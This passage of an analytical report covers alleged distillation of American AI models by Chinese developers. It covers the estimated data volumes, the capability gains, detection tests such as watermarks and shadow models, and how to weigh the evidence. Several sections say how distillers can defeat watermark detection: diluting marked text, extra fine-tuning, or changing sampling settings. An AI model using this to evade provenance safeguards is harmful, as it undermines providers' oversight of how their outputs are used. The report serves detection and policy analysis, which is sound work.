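Nobody outside the companies knows the second and third numbers. Epoch AI uses a suggestion from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. With a rounded-down 10 million exchanges, that gives MiniMax about 100 billion tokens. The average could be misleading, though. In a long coding session, the software may send the earlier conversation again with every request, so much of the 10,000 could be repetition. The table therefore also shows the result for 1,000 useful tokens per exchange, and assumes in both cases that the developer kept everything:

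| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | 0.4 billion | 4 billion |
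| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 23 billion | 230 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121 billion |

The actual amounts of training data could be well below even the figures in the lower column. Anthropic said that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, so counting them all as new data would count the same material twice. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, but Anthropic could say only that Moonshot saved at least some of them.

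These amounts are small by pretraining standards. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 20 times the highest figure in the table. But a student model doesn't need a teacher for most of what it learns.

### How much a teacher can add

The best public example is DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates averaged 5,000 tokens each, for a total of about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain V3.

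So little data can help because the student has already learned language and facts in its own pretraining. The teacher's worked solutions show it how to use them. These are the scores that Epoch AI lists, in percent, with a column added for compute per token:

| Model | Active parameters | Compute per token (R1 = 1) | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
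| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 0.86 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.38 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.19 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.04 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7B student keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA, which also tests knowledge. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, describes distillation as transferring skills with "minimal performance loss". That is fair for MATH but clearly wrong for small students on GPQA. The table also leaves out each Qwen model's score before distillation, so it doesn't show how much the students gained.

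Epoch AI looked for evidence across a wider range of tasks and found little. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks. The savings in these two cases are in tokens and parameters respectively, and neither converts neatly into compute.

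Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Savings on a narrow skill can be much larger. A developer can only distill models whose outputs it can access, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

Most of this gain comes from letting a student model reach a level that would otherwise have needed a bigger model or many more experiments. Skipping the teacher's reinforcement learning can't account for most of it, because the reinforcement learning and data preparation behind R1 took only about a twentieth as many GPU-hours as V3's final training.

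### Whether a student still needs its own reinforcement learning

Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he argues that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to become good at a wide range of agent tasks, where it has to act over many steps. On this view, a distiller still needs chips, engineers and a large collection of practice tasks.

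Anthropic's reports partly answer this argument, because they describe Claude helping with the reinforcement learning too. According to the reports, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and those grades served as the reward. Other developers had it write practice tasks or build the software environments where their models practise. This saves staff time and some experiments, but the student model still has to make all its attempts on chips the developer owns or rents. Claude's help also makes it harder to separate the terms in the formula from the first section. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for research on model architecture, and any resulting improvement would look like training efficiency.

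An OpenAI study bears on how much imitation is worth once a developer does its own reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training copies of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the version given the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest compute budget tested, and the other did better at lower budgets, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning.

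This fits Lambert's view fairly well. But both students learned from a teacher, so the study measures the value of the hidden reasoning and can't show how either student would have done without a teacher.

### Is distillation the main reason?

Anthropic said in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official quoted by The Straits Times said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

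The official's claim can be compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. If the gap in compute is tenfold, a threefold gain from a teacher would explain 48 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, and a fivefold gain would explain 70 percent. Any gain above 3.2-fold would explain more than half of the gap, making distillation the largest single explanation. "Several-fold" could mean more or less than that, so the evidence can't show whether the official is right, even about a developer that distilled on a large scale. The claim is harder to defend for a developer with as few recorded exchanges as DeepSeek had in February. Its 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to distill R1.

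Anthropic said that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It gave no scores or data volumes, so nobody can calculate a multiplier from this finding.

Blocking the campaigns could provide a better test, if the blocks work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic said in October that early results showed its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. A 90 percent cut would still leave a campaign the size of MiniMax's with 13 billion tokens at the higher conversion rate, three times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. Agent skills may require more data, but continued progress after the cut wouldn't prove that distillation had never mattered.

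### How far to trust the records

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Anthropic also used its February statement to argue for export controls, on the grounds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. But Anthropic has some reason not to exaggerate, because its dispute with Alibaba raised the question for investors of whether its lead is defensible, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

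The companies' commercial motive gives more reason to doubt what they conclude about rivals' progress than to doubt the number of exchanges they report. Several accusers name some of the same developers, but this agreement may come partly from the same records. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers in an advisory on 8 September, including the three that Anthropic had named in February. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share their findings with each other, and Anthropic also shares its own with the authorities.

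No outsider can check those records. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking part of the activity to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported that OpenAI also didn't disclose how many attempts succeeded or how many of the users had ties to Moonshot. Providers have good reasons to keep customer data private and to hide how they detect misuse. They could still let an independent auditor examine a sample of the accounts, which would test the attribution without publishing anyone's conversations.

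Even perfect records of the questions wouldn't show that a developer used the answers in a particular model. Its staff might have been writing software, comparing Claude with their own model, or collecting data they later threw away. Sometimes the provider also has evidence about the training itself. Anthropic said that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's records could connect the data with the training. Anthropic also said that Alibaba's data had helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but didn't explain how it knew.

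Dates can rule out some copied outputs as a source of a model's strength. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so the 12.1 million exchanges from July can't have contributed to it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and the exchanges Anthropic counted in June and July probably came too late for most of that model's training. The earlier campaigns and any that Anthropic missed could have helped.

Providers may miss much of the copying. Helen Toner told the Senate in April that AI companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse of their models had met with "mixed success" (Toner, 2026). Developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Anthropic said SenseTime had done so, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct campaigns. The provider's records would then show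 ordinary customers and no sign of the developer. A provider's count can therefore be higher than the amount used in training but lower than the total the developer obtained. Statistical tests on the finished model can sometimes help, because they don't depend on how the outputs reached the developer.

### The legal and commercial dispute

The Straits Times notes that distillation itself is not illegal, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate training method. The dispute is about permission and deception. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without consent. Anthropic also alleges that the account networks relied on stolen payment cards and login details, which would raise legal questions regardless of how the outputs were used. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert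 campaigns that amount to theft of intellectual property.

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The Commerce Ministry responded more sharply to the September advisory. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard.

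The last charge has some basis. Elon Musk testified in a California court that his company xAI had "partly" used distillation of OpenAI's models to train its model Grok. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that American developers also face accusations that they trained on other people's work without permission. This affects the comparison of compute, because if an American model also learned from a rival's outputs, the benchmark against which the Chinese model is measured already includes part of the gain from a teacher. It has no bearing on whether a Chinese developer ran a particular campaign.

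## Test the model for signs of a teacher

Tests on the finished model can detect copied outputs that are missing from the provider's records. The simplest test is to ask the model its name. The most reliable tests work only if the teacher's owner hid a mark in the text beforehand.

### A rival's name

Chatbots sometimes give a rival's name when a user asks what they are. Distillation can cause this, because a student trained on answers that name the teacher learns to give the same name. But the web also contains many pasted chatbot conversations and articles about ChatGPT. A model trained on ordinary web text can learn that "I am an AI model made by" usually continues with "OpenAI", even if its developer never used an OpenAI model.

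Copying a rival is unlikely to explain some cases where a model misidentifies itself. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, list cases where Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and where GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. They found such confusion in 7 of 27 models and attributed it to hallucination, because different models' answers followed clearly different patterns. Those differences are good evidence that the companies had not relabelled a rival's model. They are weaker evidence against distillation, since a student with its own pretraining would also write differently from its teacher.

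More recently, *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with indirect questions about their identity, such as riddles and invented scenarios. MiniMax-M2.5 gave a wrong name in 82 percent of conversations. That fits Anthropic's February report, in which MiniMax had by far the most exchanges with Claude. But Grok 4.1 Fast almost never gave a wrong name, although Elon Musk has testified that xAI partly used distillation to train Grok. The rate can also change quickly. It fell from 61 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent for K2.6, probably because Moonshot trained the newer model to give the right name.

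### Style and wording

Investigators can also check whether a suspect model's answers resemble the teacher's. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They trained small models on answers from three teachers, then checked whether software could pick the right teacher from four candidates, where random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Counting shared phrases identified the teacher every time when it was Llama 3.3 70B, a third of the time when it was Qwen3-8B, and never when it was GPT-OSS-120B. Comparing the meaning of the answers did no better overall.

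A rare habit shared by two models is a more useful sign that one learned from the other than a general resemblance. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual typographic characters more often than other models do. Rawat and colleagues measured how much harder it became for a model to predict o1's answers after software replaced those characters with plain codes. The increase was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models known to have learned from o1, and at most 0.037 for models that probably never had. For DeepSeek's R1 it was 0.94. This might mean that R1 learned from o1's text, but an increase about thirteen times the highest among the known cases suggests that something else contributed. The measurement depends on a comparison with an earlier model, and the one they used for R1 was far smaller than R1. They describe the test as a cue, not as standalone evidence.

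### Questions the model has seen before

A model tends to answer more confidently when its training data included the same question. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, use this to find out which questions a developer used for distillation. They give the model a question, have it choose the most probable token at every step, and record the probability of each of the first 300 tokens. The score is the average shortfall from certainty:

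score = average of (1 − probability)^0.6, over the tokens with a probability below 1

A low score suggests that the question was in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on a small set of reasoning examples. A question from the training data scored lower than one from outside it 92 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.918, where 0.5 is guessing). On two other datasets, the AUC was only 0.73 and 0.65.

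The 92 percent makes the test look stronger than it is for a single question, because an accuser also needs a low false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to flag only 1 percent of unseen questions, the test caught 47 percent of the seen ones. The test could still tell an investigator a lot when applied to many questions. If a provider had logged 1,000 questions from a suspicious account, then at the rates from the best dataset, the test should flag about 10 of them in a model that had never seen them and about 470 in one that had. But the test can't identify whose answers the model learned from, and the developer might have taken only the questions from its logs and had its own model answer them.

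### Compare the model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues identified teachers much more reliably by comparing a suspect with an earlier version of itself. A model may predict a teacher's answers well just because they are easy to predict, but an earlier version should find them easy too. An investigator collects each candidate teacher's answers to the same public questions, runs them through both versions, and calculates:

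score = average log-probability under the suspect − average log-probability under the earlier version

The most likely teacher is the candidate whose answers became most predictable between the two versions. This test identified the right teacher for all 19 laboratory students. In a separate trial, the signal appeared after a student had trained on just 32 answers. The test also identified R1 from among ten candidates for each of seven public models known to have learned from R1.

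In those trials, one of the candidates was always the teacher. In a real investigation there may be no teacher, so the investigator has to decide how far ahead of the others the top candidate must be to be named the teacher. A threshold set on the laboratory students gave the right verdict in only 54 percent of cases with the public models. The true teacher was on the list in half of those cases, so random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time. After the researchers reset the threshold using other students of R1, accuracy rose to 93 percent.

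The method therefore works best when the investigator has known students of the suspected teacher. Without them, and with the true teacher removed from the list of candidates, it wrongly named another model for 5 of the 19 laboratory students. A company such as Anthropic could train known students itself. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work, but the code is public and outsiders can repeat the tests.

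### Train look-alike models

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimate directly how often an innocent model would look guilty. They trained 50 copies of a base model on a teacher's worked reasoning and another 50 on reference answers from elsewhere. These shadow models show how well distilled and independent models each predict the teacher's text. For every question, the test calculates which group the suspect resembles more, and it adds up the results over 500 questions. It then compares the suspect's total with those of the independent shadows:

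p = (1 + number of independent shadows that score at least as high) ÷ (50 + 1)

The p-value estimates how often an independent model would match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. With a Qwen2.5-7B teacher and Llama-3.2-3B suspects, the test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones at a significance level of 0.02. With 50 shadows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02, so the test couldn't have met a stricter level. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 independent shadows. The test had to total the results across questions to separate the two groups, because individual questions gave an AUC of only about 0.67.

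The study's conditions favored the auditor, who knew 500 questions from the suspect's training data and trained the shadows by the same procedure as the suspects. In practice, those questions would have to come from the provider's logs. None of the suspects had learned from a different teacher, so the study doesn't show whether the test can distinguish a student of Claude from a student of GPT. Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal, but at a looser threshold the test still flagged the suspects trained on paraphrases.

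### Marks in the teacher's answers

A provider can make detection easier by marking its model's text. A language model often has several suitable next words and uses a random number to choose between them. A watermark instead bases that choice on a secret key and the preceding few words (Anthropic, *How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words fit it. A student trained on enough marked text picks up a faint version of this pattern.

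One type of watermark uses the key to label half of the vocabulary green at each step, and the teacher favours the green tokens. Without the key's influence, a model should choose green tokens about half the time. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious p-value for a suspect that chooses them at a rate g over n different contexts:

p = e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

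If the suspect model picks green tokens 52 percent of the time over 1,000 contexts, the p-value is 0.45, which is no evidence of a teacher. The same rate over 10,000 contexts gives a p-value of 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues improve this watermark by using a small stand-in for the student to find the green tokens that a student would learn most readily. In their hardest setting, their version caught 55 percent of students, compared with 24 percent for the ordinary green list. It flagged none of 100 innocent models, which is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. At this strength, the watermark also lowered the teacher's score on a set of school mathematics problems to 67 percent, from about 80 percent at a milder setting. Few companies would accept that drop for paying customers, so a provider might mark only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts.

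Other watermarks don't lower the teacher's quality but are harder to find in a student. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, have the teacher answer a set of questions under its real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys. For each set of answers, software calculates how the weights of a small separate model would have to change to make those answers more likely. It does the same for the suspect's answers, removes the changes that unmarked models have in common, and ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. The real key would come first by luck about once in a thousand tries.

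They tested 1,200 students for each version of the watermark. Detection was harder when the watermark used more of the preceding tokens. These are the shares of students caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, next to those of an earlier method that counts the tokens favoured by the key:

| Preceding tokens used | Chang and colleagues | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
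| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The answers it says Chinese developers collected up to July would not have carried this watermark. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 therefore came out too early to be tested for it, but the test could help with later models.

The mark also has weaknesses that matter for distillation. Coding is one of the skills distillers want most, but the mark is sparser in code because a program often allows only one correct next token. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark may be unreliable on six older models if the customer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. A distiller could avoid the mark on those models by changing a setting.

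### What a positive result is worth

A low false-positive rate doesn't by itself make a positive result reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 models learned from a particular teacher. A test that catches every student and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would flag the 10 students and about 20 innocent models. A flagged model would then have only a one-in-three chance of being a student. In general:

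chance that a flagged model is a student = prior × detection rate ÷ [prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]

The prior is the probability of distillation before the test, which is 1 percent in this example. With laboratory detection rates, the formula gives:

| Test | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Du (100% caught, 2% false positives) | 34% | 85% | 98% |
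| Chang and colleagues, 3 tokens (45% caught, 0.1%) | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Earlier watermark test, 3 tokens (1.3% caught, 0.1%) | 12% | 59% | 93% |

The same test result is therefore much stronger evidence when account records already point to a developer than when it comes from screening every model on the market. Testing one suspect against several teachers also raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 2 percent false alarm rate, have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

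The real false-positive rate can also be higher than the intended one. Chang and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of unmarked models, but the worst of their 1,000 keys flagged about 26 percent. Chance alone could have produced a rate of 14 percent for the worst key, so a fault in the test explains only part of the excess. If the 0.1 percent rate in the table were really 0.5 percent, the 82 percent would fall to 48 percent. A provider can reduce this risk by testing its key on models that can't have learned from the provider's model.

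A negative result is often weak evidence against distillation. If the prior probability of distillation is 50 percent, a negative result on the three-token test, which catches 45 percent of students, would lower it only to 35 percent.

### From the laboratory to a real accusation

Most of the students in these studies are far smaller than the models that officials worry about. Chen and Du's suspect models have 3 billion parameters and Chang and colleagues' largest student has 8.2 billion, while DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. Size may not be the main obstacle, since Chang and colleagues found that detection depended mostly on whether a student had learned the task. A bigger difference is that the students in these studies usually trained on one teacher's answers and had no further training.

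Further training can hide the signal. When Chang and colleagues trained their students on ordinary examples after distillation, the three-token test caught at most 4 percent of them at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, down from over 90 percent. Further reinforcement learning barely weakened the test. Mixing in other data also weakened it, and it did no better than chance when marked text made up 10 percent or less of the training set. This protects developers that pick up a little marked text from the web from being wrongly flagged, but it also lets distillers avoid detection by diluting what they collect.

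A provider could avoid much of this problem if the suspect model's weights are public and the provider still has the answers it sent. Running those exact answers through the suspect model caught 82 to 100 percent of the students, even after the extra training on ordinary examples. Chang and colleagues treat this as an idealised case because an outside auditor wouldn't have the answers. A provider that had traced the accounts would have them, so combining its records with the published weights may be the strongest test available.

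Teacher models have often learned from each other, which makes it hard to tell which one taught the model being tested. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the highest-ranked candidates were R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. OpenAI could have trained on these Chinese models, but they may themselves have learned from o1. The researchers regard the result as highly uncertain, partly because the only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was GPT-2, which is very old. They have better evidence that Alibaba's later QwQ-32B learned from R1, which ranked first by a wide margin and came out between the preview and the final version. Even so, QwQ-32B could have picked up R1's habits through a third model. DeepSeek's V4 poses a similar problem, because the final model learned from DeepSeek's own specialist models and might have received a rival's outputs only through them.

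The tests also can't show how the developer obtained the text. One of the seven public models that Rawat and colleagues matched to R1 learned from ready-made datasets of R1's answers. A developer that downloads such a dataset leaves the same kind of signal as one that runs thousands of fake accounts. A positive result would therefore be evidence that a model learned from Claude, but not that its developer deceived Anthropic.

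Closed models add another difficulty because they usually hide their full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues kept only R1's final answers, their method, which had identified R1 every time with the reasoning included, never identified it. Those students had trained on the full reasoning, so the result doesn't quite match the case of a developer that saw only answers. The students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out separate reasoning, are a closer match. The method ranked Llama first for all seven, but Llama's lead was large enough to count as evidence of distillation for only one.

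### Detection and performance

Even a perfect test would show only that a teacher's text was in the training data, not how much it improved the model. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B raised one student model's score on a school mathematics test from 67.3 to 68.4 percent. A similar number from GPT-OSS-120B raised another student's score from 38.1 to 53.4 percent. The method identified both teachers, despite the large difference in how much their students improved.

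The direct way to measure the teacher's contribution is to train the same model again without the teacher's text and compare the scores. For a flagship model, only the developer has the data to do this, and it would have to use scarce chips on a test that might confirm the accusations against it.

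## Weigh the evidence and allow for how late it arrives

An investigator who has followed these steps ends up with evidence of very uneven quality, such as benchmark scores, a compute estimate, a test result and an official's accusation. To combine them, it helps to ask how likely each observation would be if an explanation were true, and how likely if it were false. Only the ratio of those two chances should change anyone's mind:

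new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the explanation is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. An observation that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks damning. For a positive result on a statistical test, the ratio is the test's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate.

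### A short example

Suppose a new model sometimes calls itself by a rival's name. An official says, without giving evidence, that the developer used banned chips. An outside team then trains a small model with the published architecture and gets the savings the developer claimed. All the numbers here are illustrative:

| Observation | Explanation it bears on | Probability before | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Probability after |
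|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's name | Distillation | 50% | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Official's statement | Hidden hardware | 20% | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| Architecture reproduces | Unusual training efficiency | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |

The model's use of the wrong name is weak evidence because it can pick up that name from ordinary web text. The reproduced architecture is stronger evidence because the test would usually expose a false claim of savings. The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who gave hidden hardware a 5 percent chance beforehand should move to 14 percent after the official's statement, not 43 percent.

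The final probabilities add up to 182 percent because all three explanations can be true at once. For the same reason, the reproduced architecture is not evidence that the official is wrong. It weakens any suspicion based only on an unexplained gap in compute, but it would not weaken the evidence of a shipping record that names the developer.

### One source counts once

If three newspapers repeat the official's statement and a reader multiplies the odds by three each time, the estimated probability of hidden hardware rises from 20 percent to 87 percent. It should still be 43 percent, the result of counting the statement once, because the newspapers would have printed the story whether or not the official was right.

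Several news reports can rest on a single source. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using banned chips and distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. *White House* (Stan, 2026) traces the accusation to a single post on X. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) and Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* cover the same accusation, so a reader of all three has still heard from only one official. In November, The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* and Lianhe Zaobao's *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片* both relied on one Bloomberg report about one set of documents.

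Separate reports of smuggling can also count the same chips. Epoch AI notes that some of the smuggled chips the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 may be the same ones that appear in the later Super Micro indictment. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers but didn't say what share of the chips came in them, so nobody can subtract the overlap.

A second report adds information if its evidence comes from a different source. The chip fingerprint that Will DePue reported for DeepSeek's V4 came from the model's published weights, so it supports the official's claim about Blackwells without relying on the official's source.

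### What the speakers gain

A speaker's interests affect how likely they are to make a claim if it is false. If the official in the example would have made the accusation 25 percent of the time even without hidden chips, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the probability rises only from 20 to 23 percent. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as DeepSeek's admission that V4 trailed the leading models, deserve more weight.

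Developers attract customers and investors by appearing efficient, and admitting that they used banned chips could bring sanctions. Their American rivals would rather attribute a strong model to copying than to better engineering, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sell the outputs they say others copied. Nvidia loses sales when export rules tighten. Swanson and Tobin reported in January 2025 that both Nvidia and the US government had argued that smuggling was limited. Widespread smuggling would have made the government's controls look weak.

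Officials who want tighter controls benefit from evidence of evasion, while those who want looser ones benefit from evidence that Chinese engineers can do without the chips. China's government credits domestic research, investment and international cooperation. Research firms such as SemiAnalysis sell their analysis, and a large estimate of hidden chips gets more attention than an admission that nobody knows. But these firms also depend on a reputation for accuracy, which limits how much they can exaggerate.

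People on both sides of the policy debate have cited the same models. Brookings took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls had backfired, while Dario Amodei discussed the same company in an argument for strict controls. Swanson and Tobin thought the controls had both encouraged Chinese ingenuity and clearly held back China's AI. The Trump administration threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, whereas Nvidia's chief executive, according to Stan, recommended embracing Chinese AI.

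Both sides can use the same facts because they disagree about what would have happened under other rules. If DeepSeek trained V3 on legal H800s, the controls failed to stop it, but an earlier ban on the H800 might have.

### How late each kind of evidence arrives

| Evidence | Usual delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Days | Kimi K3 had strong results on some coding tests within about a week of its unveiling in July 2026 |
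| Weights and technical reports | Days to weeks | Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July |
| Independent replication and testing | Months | DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026; DePue's fingerprint study came out in November |
| Provider disclosures | Months, at the provider's choice | Anthropic reported in September 2026 on exchanges from May to July |
| Trade data | Months, and longer for a full analysis | C4ADS published its study of shipments from 2023 to 2025 in 2026 |
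| Company filings | Up to a year | A bank filed loan contracts that named Moonshot on 6 August 2026; Bloomberg reported them on 10 November |
| Court cases | One to several years | Servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025; the Super Micro arrests came in March 2026, before any trial |
| Intelligence | Perhaps never | In February 2026 an official said DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, but not how the government knew |

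Some evidence also disappears. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Bloomberg asked the companies about the loan contracts on 3 November, and afterwards the entries in the official database no longer mentioned Moonshot. The company disputed the documents' accuracy and said it knew nothing about the loans. An investigator should therefore save a copy of any filing before asking about it.

Governments often know things long before the public does. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Super Micro's shipments to the alleged front company and the indictment. An official who makes a claim without giving public evidence may therefore have excellent evidence for it, but outsiders can't tell when that is the case.

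Investors and politicians don't wait for most of this evidence. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January. By then outsiders had R1's weights and benchmark scores, but DeepSeek didn't publish how much compute its reinforcement learning used until September. Officials were already reconsidering the export controls when the argument over DeepSeek began, because President Trump had ordered a review of loopholes in them on 20 January, his first day in office.

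The reaction to K3 was about as fast. Semafor compares the fall in American technology shares to the DeepSeek shock. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the following week, and Kratsios made his accusation a day later, before the planned release of the weights.

Missing evidence means little if it would not normally have appeared yet. Suppose that only 2 percent of smuggling cases reach court within six months. The absence of a case after six months then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and barely lowers the odds of smuggling, though the absence of a case after five years would lower them more.

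### Faster disclosure and its costs

Ríos and colleagues want developers to state their training hardware as a standard part of every release. This would be almost no burden to an honest developer and would provide evidence on the day of release. A dishonest developer could lie, but a fingerprint or shipping record might later expose the lie, a risk it doesn't run by staying silent. American companies would have to change too, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses which chips it used for which model.

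Cloud operators could report regularly on their large customers for rented chips, building on the customer checks that the November 2026 rule requires. Operators would have to do the paperwork and might lose clients to providers that asked fewer questions. Location checks could similarly speed up the search for smuggled chips.

If Anthropic and OpenAI gave their account records to a neutral examiner, a leak could expose customers' conversations and the companies' detection methods. The United States and China would also both have to trust the examiner. China would find CAISI hard to accept because it belongs to the department that writes the chip rules.

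### Checking a training run from its records

The most direct check would be to audit the training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines a training transcript as the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. A developer might also be able to fake a transcript that ends in exactly the same weights.

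Auditors can repeat small segments instead. The developer first commits to the records by publishing a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The auditor then picks segments at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching a run with made-up segments:

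chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − share of segments made up)^(segments checked)

If one in ten segments is false, 22 checks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred is false, the same chance takes about 230 checks. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabrication from training statistics, without repeating any work, but this failed when the cheater copied the statistics of a genuine run.

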